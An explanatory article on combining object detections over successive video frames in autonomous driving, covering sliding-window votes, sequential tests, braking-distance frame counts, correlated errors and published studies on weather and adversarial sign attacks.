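# Combining detections over successive video frames in autonomous driving

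## Many frames of one sign, and the time left to act on them

Temporal aggregation is the stage of a driving system that combines the outputs from several successive video frames, or still images from the vehicle's camera, into one judgement about what is on the road. At the usual 20 to 30 frames a second, the camera captures a stop sign dozens of times as the car approaches, and the detection software will find the sign in some frames and miss it in others. The car can only stop or drive on, so the system needs a rule for turning these mixed results into a single answer.

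Cameras that read traffic signs are now common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such cameras for at least 13. Some cars only display the sign to the driver, while others, including Teslas, try to react to it automatically.

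### From camera to brake

A detector, which is a neural network, takes in a single frame and outputs a list of detections, each giving an object's class and its place in the image. The aggregation stage collects these lists over time and determines which objects to treat as real. A planner then chooses what the car should do about them, and a controller works the brakes, throttle and steering. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such a system in a driving simulator. After the detector, they used a tracker that keeps a running record of each object, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. No stage after the detector handles images, so if the record of a stop sign is missing when the planner needs it, the planner proceeds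 as if there were no stop sign.

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) separates reading a sign into two tasks, finding where the sign is in the image and identifying which sign it is. A detector can miss a stop sign that is in the frame, make a false detection by reporting a stop sign where there is only a red advertisement or foliage, or find the sign but give it the wrong class. For the car, a wrong class amounts to both a miss and a false detection. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports an approach to a printed stop sign in which the detector took the sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others.

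A second sensor may detect a pedestrian or another vehicle that the camera missed, but Pavlitska and colleagues point out that only the camera can read signs. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, therefore cannot make up for the camera's errors on signs. Using only its own sensors, the car can check one frame of a sign only against other frames.

### Errors that someone causes on purpose

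A hiding attack is a physical alteration, such as a sticker on the sign, meant to make the detector miss a real object. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, classes it as a false-negative attack, which groups it with ordinary missed detections. Attacks have also worked with a patch placed elsewhere in the scene, without touching the object.

An appearing attack is a physical pattern meant to make the system detect an object that is not there, at a place the attacker chooses. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) used both terms for object detectors and reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances between 1 and 25 metres.

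Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern with full knowledge of the target model's architecture, weights and data. An attacker is unlikely to know this much about a car on sale, because its software is closed, so white-box attacks are mostly useful for establishing the worst case.

A transfer attack doesn't require that knowledge. The attacker designs the pattern on another model, usually a public one, and tries it on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues (2024) regard this as the most realistic threat to commercial systems and tested cars against it.

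The success of either kind of attack can be measured at two levels. The frame-level attack success rate is the share of single frames in which the attack has its effect. System-level attack success refers to what the vehicle finally displays or does, such as running the stop sign. A good aggregation stage, which combines single-frame detections into the system's output, should keep system-level success far below the frame-level rate.

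### The case for a vote

The central idea comes from Lu and colleagues, who were responding to work showing that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misread it, and that some of these changes survived printing and photographing. They argued that as a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle shifts, so a pattern that works at one distance stops working at the next. The detector may therefore miss the attacked sign over part of the approach, but it will still find it over the rest. A control system should then be able to recover the sign with "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm over the frames".

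Such a rule is a sliding-window vote, which accepts an object when the detector has found it in at least M of the last N frames. In a majority vote, M is more than half of N. The same argument applies without an attacker, because glare or a passing lorry that spoils a few frames also leaves the rest intact.

Voting over frames works only if the frames with errors don't all come together and the correct frames arrive while the car can still use them. On the first condition, Lu and colleagues noted that ordinary detector errors look random, while the effects of an attack are consistent. On the second, they expected attacks to be weaker at long range, so that the vote would start with a run of correct frames once the sign came within the detector's reach. But they also observed that the detector had trouble with any small, distant stop sign, altered or not, so the frames that are supposed to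 build the early majority are the ones in which even an unaltered sign is hardest to find. How much this matters depends on how many frames there are and how large the sign is in each.

### Size in the image

A simple model of the camera, the pinhole model, gives the size of an object in the image:

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance

The focal length, a measure of how strongly the lens magnifies, is also in pixels here. For the real width, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the sign manual of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), sets a stop sign at 30 by 30 inches (0.76 m) on single-lane roads and 36 by 36 inches (0.91 m) on multi-lane ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide covers about 17 pixels at 45 m, 25 at 30 m and 50 at 15 m. The larger sign covers 17 pixels from about 10 m farther away. If the software shrinks the image before passing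 it to the detector, as Lu and colleagues describe for theirs, all these widths shrink in proportion.

At a steady speed the frames fall at equal intervals of distance, and because width goes with the inverse of distance, they do not fall at equal intervals of size. A car that films the sign from 45 m down to 15 m spends half its frames between 45 and 30 m, while the sign grows only from 17 pixels to 25. Wang and colleagues (2023) worked this out in general. If η is the frame rate, v the speed, f the focal length, L the real width and s the width in pixels, the number of frames per pixel of growth is

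η × f × L / (v × s²)

At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, the sign takes about six frames to grow by one pixel at 45 m, and less than one frame at 15 m. Sign sizes counted over 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph were also skewed toward small sizes. Earlier attack designs sampled sizes evenly from a range, as if a car spent equal time with the sign at every size. Averaging detection rates evenly over sizes gives the close, easy frames far more weight than they have on the road.

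### How many frames come in time

Frames of the sign go on arriving until the car has passed it, but the late ones are useless for stopping. The decision point is the last place on the approach at which the vehicle can still start to brake and stop in time. Wang and colleagues (2023) put it at the minimum braking distance and argue that detections inside it have a negligible effect on whether the car runs the sign. The number of usable frames is then

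frames = (distance of first detection − distance of decision point) × frame rate / speed

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 m in a second, or 0.45 m between frames at 30 frames a second. Wang and colleagues give the braking distance at this speed as around 15 m. If we assume the sign is at the stop line, a car that can detect it from 45 m has 30 m left before it must brake, which is 2.2 seconds or about 67 frames. A car that can detect it only from 20 m has 5 m left, or about 11 frames. At 20 frames a second the counts drop to about 45 and 7. Both detection distances are realistic. Wang and colleagues tested four detectors on phone footage of an unaltered stop sign, and YOLO v2 never found it beyond 20 m, while Faster R-CNN found it in every frame out to 45 m.

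Everything else depends on the figure of 15 m. For a car that brakes to a standstill on level ground, the distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Stopping from 13.4 m/s within 15 m therefore takes a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², which Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in their tests as the maximum for a vehicle. This is a hard stop on a good road. Oxfordshire County Council's *Cut your speed* page gives a similar distance, 14 m at 30 mph, as a general guide and warns that braking takes twice as long in the wet.

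Road designers assume gentler braking than a hard stop. *Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), uses a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared, or 3.4 m/s². About 90 percent of drivers brake harder than this, and the rate lets them keep control of the steering on a wet surface. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 mph needs 26 m to stop. The following counts assume 30 frames a second. The hard-braking distances come from the formula above, and those for the wet-road rate are TxDOT's values in metres.

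| Speed | Hard braking, 6.0 m/s² | Usable frames if found from 45 m / 20 m | Wet-road rate, 3.4 m/s² | Usable frames if found from 45 m / 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 93 / 26 | 18 m | 72 / 5 |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 67 / 11 | 26 m | 42 / 0 |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 47 / 0 | 36 m | 18 / 0 |
| 40 mph | 27 m | 31 / 0 | 47 m | 0 / 0 |

Higher speed lengthens the braking distance and spreads the frames further apart, so the number of usable frames under hard braking falls by two thirds between 25 and 40 mph. At the wet-road braking rate, no usable frames remain at 40 mph, because the decision point is farther from the sign than the better detector's range, and no voting rule can help. A detector that can only find the sign within 20 m finds it too late to stop even at 30 mph in the wet.

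Slopes and road surfaces shift the decision point as well. The standard formula in AASHTO (1994), the design text of the American association of state highway officials, covers both:

braking distance in metres = V² / (254 × (f ± G))

Here V is the speed in km/h, f is now the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and G is the gradient as a fraction, positive uphill and negative downhill. A University of Idaho page lists wet-road friction as 0.35 at 30 mph and 0.32 at 40 mph. At 30 mph, the formula gives a braking distance of 26 m on a level road, the same as TxDOT's figure. A 5% downgrade increases it to nearly 31 m, and the extra 4 to 5 metres leave about ten fewer frames. Braking distances on ice would be far longer than these if Oxfordshire County Council's figure of a tenfold increase is even roughly right.

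The distance at which a sign first comes into view can also vary. The Federal Highway Administration's *Stopping Sight Distance* lists hill crests, bridge piers, walls and vegetation on the inside of bends among the things that shorten the view ahead. Designers of an aggregation stage should therefore count the available frames for the worst approaches the car will drive, and measure the first-detection distance with the actual camera and detector. More frames are usable for a speed-limit sign than for a stop sign, because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards and detections are still useful until the car has almost reached it.

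### What waiting costs

All these counts assume that the car starts to brake the moment it reaches the decision point. For human drivers, LibreTexts' *Sight Distance*, an engineering text, adds the distance the car covers while the driver perceives and decides, because the braking formula alone leaves out reaction time. TxDOT allows 2.5 seconds for this, or 34 m at 30 mph. A computer needs less time than that to process an image, but voting over several frames adds its own delay.

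Suppose that the detector finds nothing until the car is 20 m from the sign, and finds it in every frame from then on. A majority vote over the last 30 frames starts with a window full of blanks. It accepts the sign only when more than half the window has turned over, which takes about 15 frame intervals, or half a second. In general, the distance that the car covers in the meantime is

cost of delay = speed × (N / 2) / frame rate

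At 30 mph this is 2.2 m for a window of 10 frames, 4.5 m for 20, 6.7 m for 30 and 13.4 m for 60. At 40 mph it is 8.9 m for the 30-frame window. The distance is longer with a slower camera, because the same number of frames takes longer to arrive. At 20 frames a second and 30 mph, it is 10 m for the 30-frame window.

For the sign that comes into reach at 20 m, with the decision point at 15 m, a 20-frame window lets the vote accept the sign at about 15.5 m, just in time. With a 30-frame window, the vote accepts it at 13.3 m, and by the braking formula the car still crosses the line at roughly 10 mph even when it brakes as hard as it can. The ten extra frames, which look harmless on a test bench, turn a legal stop into a violation even though the detector makes no mistakes inside 20 m. Each frame the detector missed would leave the car closer to the line when the vote accepts the sign.

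The same delay matters much less when the detector can pick up the sign at 45 m. The 30-frame vote then accepts the sign at 38 m, which leaves plenty of room to brake on a dry road. On a wet road, with braking at 3.4 m/s², the car has 1.4 seconds between first detection and the decision point, little more than half of what TxDOT allows a human driver. The vote takes half a second of that, leaving about 0.9 seconds for computing and brake response.

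### Missing a real sign, braking for a false one

Acting on the first detection minimizes delay, but it also makes the car respond to every false detection. A camera at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames in an hour, most of them with no stop sign in view. If a detector reported a false sign in one frame in ten thousand, which would be a respectable rate, a car that acted on single frames would brake for a nonexistent sign about eleven times an hour. Requiring several frames to agree removes most of these errors, provided that the false detections are brief and scattered.

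Wang and colleagues (2024) list sign violations and unexpected emergency braking among the harms that attacks on sign recognition could cause. Hiding attacks aim to cause the first and appearing attacks the second, and changing a voting rule to reduce one tends to increase the other. A higher M makes it harder to pass off a false sign as real but easier to miss a real one. A longer window with the same proportion of hits filters out longer bursts of error, but the car travels further before it responds. The harm from either error depends on the situation. A missed stop sign may do no harm at an empty crossroads but kill someone at a busy one, and a sudden stop is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind.

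The number of frames the car can use also depends on how hard it plans to brake. At 30 mph, planning for the gentle rate means deciding 26 m from the sign, after 42 frames. The car can then release the brake after a mild slowing if later frames contradict the detection. If it plans to brake hard, it can wait until 15 m and use 67 frames, but after waiting that long it must brake hard whether the sign is real or false.

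## Voting over frames

For each object that may be a sign, the system keeps a short list, with a 1 for each recent frame in which the detector found it and a 0 for each frame in which it did not. A sliding-window vote then takes three steps per frame:

1. Add the newest 1 or 0 to the list, and drop the oldest entry once the list holds more than N.
2. Count the ones.
3. Accept the object if the count is at least M.

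A tracker must first establish that the detections belong to the same object. To classify a traffic sign, the system then chooses the class predicted in the most frames. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, break ties in favour of the most recent frame, which usually shows the sign at its largest.

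This kind of vote needs no training and almost no computing time. An engineer can read the N entries to see why the car accepted a sign.

### What a vote does to the error rate

Suppose the detector finds a real sign in each frame with probability p, and that the result in one frame has no bearing on the next. Any particular pattern of k detections and N − k misses then has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), whatever its order. There are C(N, k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!) such patterns. Adding up every count that passes the vote gives the binomial formula:

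P(accept) = Σ (k = M to N) C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

For a majority of five frames (N = 5, M = 3) and a per-frame detection rate of 0.8, this is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

With a per-frame detection rate of 0.4, the same sum gives 0.317. A majority vote raises detection rates that are above one half and lowers those below it, and longer windows increase both effects. Over 25 frames, 0.8 becomes 0.9996 and 0.4 becomes 0.154. A hiding attack that succeeds in 60% of individual frames therefore succeeds in 68% of five-frame windows and 85% of 25-frame windows.

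The same formula applies to false detections, with the per-frame false detection rate q in place of p. For example, a detector might report a red advertisement as a stop sign in 5% of frames. The table gives the chance that a five-frame window passes for each choice of M.

| M (of N = 5) | Real sign, p = 0.8 | Real sign, p = 0.4 | Advertisement, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 92% | 23% |
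| 2 | 99.3% | 66% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 32% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 74% | 9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 33% | 1% | 0.00003% |

Lowering M from 3 to 2 doubles the chance of accepting the poorly visible sign and multiplies the chance of accepting the advertisement by about twenty.

These probabilities are for a single window, but the window slides as the car approaches the sign. A car with 67 usable frames gets 13 windows that share no frames, and many more that overlap. If the system keeps a sign once any one window has passed, a sign with a per-frame rate of 0.4 has a probability of at least 1 − 0.683^13, or 99%, of passing the 3-of-5 vote at some point. Over the same 67 frames, the advertisement's probability of passing rises from 0.12% to between 1.5% and 5%. How the system stores and uses a sign after accepting it therefore matters as much as M.

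### Choosing M and N

Nothing makes a majority the natural choice. The best M depends on how costly each error is and how often each can occur. Let r be the cost of accepting a false object times the share of candidates that are false, divided by the cost of missing a real sign times the share that are real. For independent frames, the rule with the lowest expected cost takes M as the first whole number at or above

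[ln r + N × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))] / ln[p × (1 − q) / (q × (1 − p))]

With p = 0.8, q = 0.05 and N = 5, the result is 1.8 if false acceptances and misses are equally serious (r = 1), so M should be 2. If a false acceptance is a hundred times as serious as a miss, the result is 2.9 and M should be 3. If a miss is a hundred times as serious, the result is 0.7 and the car should act on a single detection. Requiring a majority is exactly right when r = 1 and the detector's miss rate equals its false detection rate. Detectors tuned for few false detections have a much higher miss rate than false detection rate, which favors an M below half of N.

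The number of usable frames limits N. In the earlier example of a car at 30 mph whose detector finds the sign only from 20 m, about 11 frames arrive before the decision point. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 40% of them. A majority vote over all 11 (M = 6) accepts the sign in time on 25% of approaches, while a 3-of-11 vote accepts it on 88%. However, the 3-of-11 vote also accepts the advertisement detected in 5% of frames 1.5% of the time, while the majority vote almost never does.

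M and N also affect delay in different ways. A new sign passes the vote at its M-th detection, which comes after M / p frames on average if the window is long enough to hold all M detections. At p = 0.8, this is 3.75 frames for M = 3 and 5 frames for M = 4, a difference of about half a metre of travel at 30 mph. A larger N doesn't lengthen this wait, but it keeps old entries in the list for longer, which is harmless for a stop sign but not for a traffic light, whose state changes.

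Work on traffic lights accordingly uses short windows and treats the states unequally. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) adds a recognition module to a driving agent based on a large language model. It keeps the states from the current frame and the two before it, and gives priority to the safety-critical ones. The simplest rule of this kind would stop the car if any of the three frames showed red, and require three greens before letting it proceed. If the detector reads a red light correctly in 90% of frames, this rule detects it 99.9% of the time. If the detector mistakes green for red in 2% of frames, the car brakes at a green light in about 6% of windows.

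A plain majority vote would also fail on a flashing light, because the lamp is dark in many of the frames. In *aUToLights*, Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023) describe a system for the University of Toronto's self-driving car that combines detections from several cameras and handles flashing lights and brief occlusions. They report better results than with single frames from a single camera. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2025) feed consecutive frames into one neural network instead of taking a separate vote.

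### Giving some frames more weight

A plain vote counts a blurred 17-pixel sign at 45 m as much as a sharp 50-pixel one at 15 m. A weighted vote replaces the count with a weighted share:

accept if Σ (wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ≥ θ

Here dᵢ is the 1 or 0 for frame i, wᵢ is its weight and θ is the threshold. With equal weights and θ = M / N, this is the ordinary vote.

Giving every frame an equal vote can be less accurate than using the best frame alone. Suppose three frames give the right class with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, while the last frame alone is right 90% of the time. If there are only two classes, the best weight for each frame is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability of being right. The weights here are 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20, so the last frame decides the result even when the other two disagree with it.

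The designer rarely knows p for each frame and must use a substitute, such as the sign's apparent size or the detector's confidence. *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues that tried both equal weights and weights by size on video, and reached 99.48% accuracy on one dataset. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) uses the product of the frame's contrast, its sharpness and a quality factor. The quality factor is 1 if the mean confidence of all detections in the frame is above 0.6, and 0.5 otherwise.

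Those weights depend on the quality of the whole image, so a crisp frame with a tiny sign gets as much weight as a crisp frame with a large one, and a clean photograph of an altered sign gets full weight. Weighting votes by confidence has a similar weakness, since it helps only to the extent that confident detections are more often correct. If an attack makes the detector confident in a wrong answer, that answer gets more weight.

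### Adding up evidence until it is enough

A sequential test drops the fixed window. Each frame adds to a running sum, and the system decides when the sum is high or low enough. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the method during the Second World War. The amount that each frame adds is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the frame's result is if the sign is real than if it is not:

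- a detection adds ln(p / q)
- a miss adds ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)), which is negative

If α is the tolerable chance of accepting a false object and β the tolerable chance of dismissing a real sign, the system accepts the object once the sum reaches ln((1 − β) / α) and dismisses it once the sum falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). Between the two thresholds, the system waits for another frame.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.05 again, a detection adds 2.77 and a miss subtracts 1.56. For α = 0.001 and β = 0.01 the thresholds are 6.90 and −4.60. Three detections in a row bring the sum to 8.32, so the system accepts after the third frame, a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. Three misses in a row bring it to −4.67, and the system dismisses the object. A mixed run takes longer:

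| Frame | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | detected | 2.77 |
| 2 | missed | 1.21 |
| 3 | detected | 3.99 |
| 4 | detected | 6.76 |
| 5 | detected | 9.53, accept |

Over all possible sequences, the sequential test takes an average of 4.4 frames to decide about a real sign and 3.5 to decide about a false one. A fixed window needs nine frames, with M = 4, to keep both errors within the same limits. However, a 4-of-9 vote can also accept a sign at its fourth detection, after about five frames on average, so the sequential test is only around half a frame faster for real signs. Its larger benefits are that the designer sets the two error rates directly and that p can change with distance.

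At long range, where the detector might find a real sign in only 30% of frames, a detection adds 1.79 and a miss subtracts 0.31. Close up, where the rate might be 95%, a detection adds 2.94 and a miss subtracts the same amount. A miss at 45 m is expected, so it counts much less against the sign than a miss at 15 m. Weighting votes by size aims at the same effect, but here the weights come from measured detection rates.

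The test must restart after dismissing an object, because a real sign that is still out of range also produces three misses in a row. Each restart gives a false object another chance to be accepted, so α limits the probability of error in one run of the test, not over a whole drive.

A sequential test can't reliably confirm a sign that the detector finds in too few frames. Each detection adds 2.77 to the sum and each miss subtracts 1.56, so the sum tends to rise only if the detector finds the sign in more than 36% of frames. This threshold is lower than the 50% needed for a majority vote, but if an attack pushes the detection rate below it, further frames count on average as evidence against the sign. The test's error limits also assume that frames are independent, as the binomial formula does.

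### Votes on recorded approaches

Groß and colleagues tested majority voting on a German dataset of 1,307 approaches to traffic signs, with about 30 images each. They added rain, haze, darkness, dirt, motion blur and other defects to the images, in combinations drawn from weather records and street locations. Most defects stayed the same throughout an approach, as they would on the road. A neural network classified each image, and the vote combined its predictions over runs of ten images with random starting points.

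The network alone misclassified 7.89% of the images. With the vote, the error fell to 5.57% on average over the ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth. The vote gave no gain in the first two steps, because the tie rule returns the latest answer, but it did better than single images from the third step on. Part of the fall to 3.69% would have happened without the vote, since the sign appears larger over the run and single-image errors also become rarer.

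If the errors were independent, the error after ten images would be below 0.1% by the binomial formula. The measured error is dozens of times higher. Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between errors to conditions that stay constant or change slowly, such as a steamed-up lens, which spoils successive frames.

Their main interest was in how far the car can trust the result of a vote. A planner could use such an estimate to choose between slowing gently and braking hard. Starting from an uncertainty for each image, meaning the estimated probability that its class is wrong, they compared several ways of combining the values:

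- Multiplying them treats the frames as independent. Three images with an uncertainty of 8% each would give 0.05%. This method was severely overconfident.
- Taking the highest value was safe but too pessimistic to be of much use.
- Taking the lowest value did better on the whole, but it favours whichever image happens to have an estimate that is too optimistic.
- A decision tree, trained on features of the run so far, did best.

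The comparison used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The tree scored 0.036, against 0.048 for the lowest value, 0.049 for the product and 0.059 for the highest value. It used four features: the share of images that agree with the vote, the length of the run, the number of different classes seen, and the summed certainty of the agreeing images. The share and the summed certainty alone gave the same result as all four. In 66% of cases, the method could estimate the chance of error at 0.72%, at a confidence level of 99.9%. A system that already votes can calculate the share of agreeing images from its vote counts.

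Every image in this test was a cropped picture of a sign, so the results measure only how well voting chooses a sign's class. They don't show how voting handles signs the detector misses altogether or objects that are not signs.

Atif and colleagues also worked with cropped signs, but asked whether a trained classifier can combine frames better than a vote. A first classifier gives each frame a probability for each of eight or nine broad categories of sign. A second classifier combines the probabilities from the last two or three frames into a final answer. They tried eight methods for this second stage, including majority voting, and also tested a recurrent neural network that reads the frames in order. The data came from Germany, Belgium and Italy.

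The Italian set is the most informative, since it includes night and fog, and single-frame methods had already solved the German set. The best single-frame classifier, the InceptionV3 network, reached 96.03%. Combining its outputs by majority vote gave 98.37% with two frames and 98.00% with three. A nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar examples in the training data, reached 100% with either two or three frames. The recurrent network reached 97.56% with two frames and 99.00% with three.

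These gains are less certain than they look. The single-frame scores are based on 1,159 test images, but the two-frame scores are all multiples of 1/123, matching the 123 test sequences. The three-frame scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that they are based on 100 sequences. The difference between 98.37% and 100% is then two sequences, and a perfect score on 100 sequences is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The perfect scores are also the best among 48 combinations of classifier and window length on the same test set. If the decision for each sequence used its last and largest images, some of the improvement over single frames would come from the larger image size alone.

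A simple majority vote would have avoided one error in the Belgian data, where each sign appears in three simultaneous photographs. In two photographs, the first classifier recognized a diamond-shaped priority sign with a probability of 0.999. The third was blurred and taken from another angle, and the classifier rated a stop sign more likely. The trained second stage, in this case a support vector machine, wrongly output "stop sign".

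The trained combiners in this study are also slow. On the test computer, the nearest-neighbour stage with two frames took 0.56 seconds per image with AlexNet, a small network, and 1.6 seconds with InceptionV3, including the first classification. Atif and colleagues consider this fast enough because vehicles rarely sample more than one frame a second for sign recognition. At 30 mph, a car sampling at that rate would get two or three images between 45 m and 15 m. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but a vote adds almost nothing to the detector's running time on any hardware.

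### A vote inside a larger defence

Joshi and colleagues used voting against deliberate attacks as well as bad weather. Their system has two forward cameras, with a 50-degree view for medium range and a 25-degree view for long range. It coarsens the colours and smooths the image, softens the detector's probabilities, and uses whichever camera gives the less ambiguous result in each frame. It then takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames. On 100 test sequences covering highways, cities, night and rain, the full system cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. The detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false detections, rose from 70.2% to 79.8%.

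The study does not isolate the share due to voting. An earlier version under the same title, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), lists what happened as the parts went in one after another:

| Part added | Attack success | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 37.4% | |
| Coarser colours and smoothing | 34.2% | 3.2 |
| Softened probabilities | 30.8% | 3.4 |
| Choice of the less ambiguous camera | 27.3% | 3.5 |
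| Check between the two cameras | 23.6% | 3.7 |
| Voting over frames | 18.2% | 5.4 |

Voting accounts for 5.4 of the 19.2 points, the largest gain from a single step. But it was added last, after the other parts had already removed some of the errors, and it was not tested on its own. If it had been added first, its measured gain might have been larger, because it could have removed errors that smoothing also removes, or smaller, because the frames it counted would have contained more errors.

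The study also uses an unusual definition of attack success rate, which counts every object that the system misses or misclassifies under any of the disturbances, including rain, fog and dirt as well as attacks. Against an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, the system still missed or misclassified 26.4% of objects, compared with 42.1% without the defence. The two versions of the study report identical headline results but give different lengths for the test clips, at least 15 seconds in the first and one second in the second, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

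The 2026 version adds a comparison of window lengths with the rest of the stack in place. Attack success was 21.4% with three frames, 19.1% with five, 18.2% with seven, 17.8% with 15 and 17.6% with 30. Joshi and colleagues chose seven because a 30-frame window, by their count, delays the decision by a second. Even with seven frames, a car at 100 km/h travels 6.5 m during the delay, and they attribute 87 of the 548 remaining failures to delay at high speed.

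Going from seven frames to 30 removed only 0.6 points of error, whereas independent errors would have almost vanished in a 30-frame vote. The disturbances in the study last two to five seconds, far longer than the 0.23 seconds that a seven-frame window covers. Joshi and colleagues argue that overlapping windows make up for this, since the system takes 90 votes during a three-second glare. But in the middle of that glare, all seven frames in the window are affected, and the next vote reuses six of them.

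## When successive frames fail together

The binomial formula treats each frame as an independent trial, but at 30 mph and 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are only 45 cm apart. If low sun blinds the camera in one frame, it does so in the next. The same branch covers the same corner of the sign, the same dirt is on the lens, and a sign that was too small to detect at 45 m is hardly larger at 44.5 m. Some causes last for the whole approach, such as fading on the sign, a gap in the training images, or a sticker that an attacker has put on the sign.

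In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give a general reason to expect successive frames to fail together: a detector probably makes the same error when it gets nearly the same input twice. The inputs are most alike when the camera stands still. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014), a paper on mobile robots, points out that successive images of a stationary scene then differ only by sensor noise. If a car is waiting at a junction with a half-hidden sign in view, another thirty frames therefore add almost no information.

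### Brief misses and lasting ones

Voting works well on misses that last a frame or two. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines the shortest kind as a drop in the detector's confidence score of at least a tenth, to below 0.6, between frames where the score is at least 0.5. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls similar misses "detector flicker" and lists partial occlusion, blur, and changes in lighting or size as causes. The object is still visible, but its score has fallen below the threshold. A 3-of-5 vote still detects the object if any two frames in its window have such misses.

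If the detector misses an object for more frames than the vote tolerates, the vote reports that no object is there. A dazzled camera and an empty road both fill the window with zeros, so the planner cannot tell from the count which one caused them.

Wrong classes can also persist across frames. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a sign-recognition system for in-car hardware, reports that voting suppresses rapid label changes but not slow ones, such as when the label for a partly covered sign alternates between two similar classes over several seconds. The system therefore locks a label once it has enough support and changes it only when there is enough evidence against it. This stops the alternation, but it also prolongs the error if the locked label is wrong.

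No single duration separates brief errors from lasting ones. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an error as persistent when it fills 10 of 15 frames at 30 frames a second, because about half a second is the critical time for reacting to a false object. For a 3-of-5 vote, the boundary is three frames, or a tenth of a second at that rate. When the car has only 11 usable frames during its approach, a miss of 0.4 seconds covers all of them.

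### What a correlated frame is worth

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is to ask how many independent frames would carry as much information as the N frames the system has. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two frames, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. Then

effective number of frames = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If every pair of N readings has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent readings. With ρ = 0.3, 15 frames are equivalent to 15 / 5.2, or about 2.9, independent frames.

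| Frames | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of frames never exceeds 1 / ρ, however many arrive. Joshi and colleagues' results flattened similarly when they lengthened their window from seven frames to 30.

Suppose each approach to a sign has its own detection rate, high on a clear day and low in fog. If the rates average 0.8 and follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1) with ρ = 0.3, a 3-of-5 vote finds the sign 85% of the time, compared with 94% for independent frames. Even with an unlimited number of frames, a majority vote would find it only 88% of the time, because the detection rate is below one half in the other 12% of approaches.

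### Runs of misses

A model with equal correlation between all pairs of frames is suitable when the cause of the misses lasts for the whole approach. When the cause is brief, such as glare between two buildings or a passing lorry, frames close together should be more alike than frames a second apart. This can be described by a two-state chain, in which the detector either finds or misses the sign in each frame, and the chance of a miss depends only on whether it found the sign in the previous frame.

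If a detector misses an object in 20% of frames overall, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, then a miss must follow a detection with probability 0.025. Misses come in runs of 10 frames on average, separated by runs of about 40 detections. The probability of missing the object in five given successive frames is 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.13, compared with 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003 if the frames were independent.

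| Overall miss rate 20% | Independent frames | Two-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a run of misses | 1.25 frames | 10 frames |
| Five misses in a row | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3-of-5 vote finds the sign | 94% | 80% |
| 1-of-5 vote finds the sign | 99.97% | 87% |

The five-frame majority vote now does no better than single-frame detection. It still removes isolated misses, but most missed frames belong to runs longer than its window.

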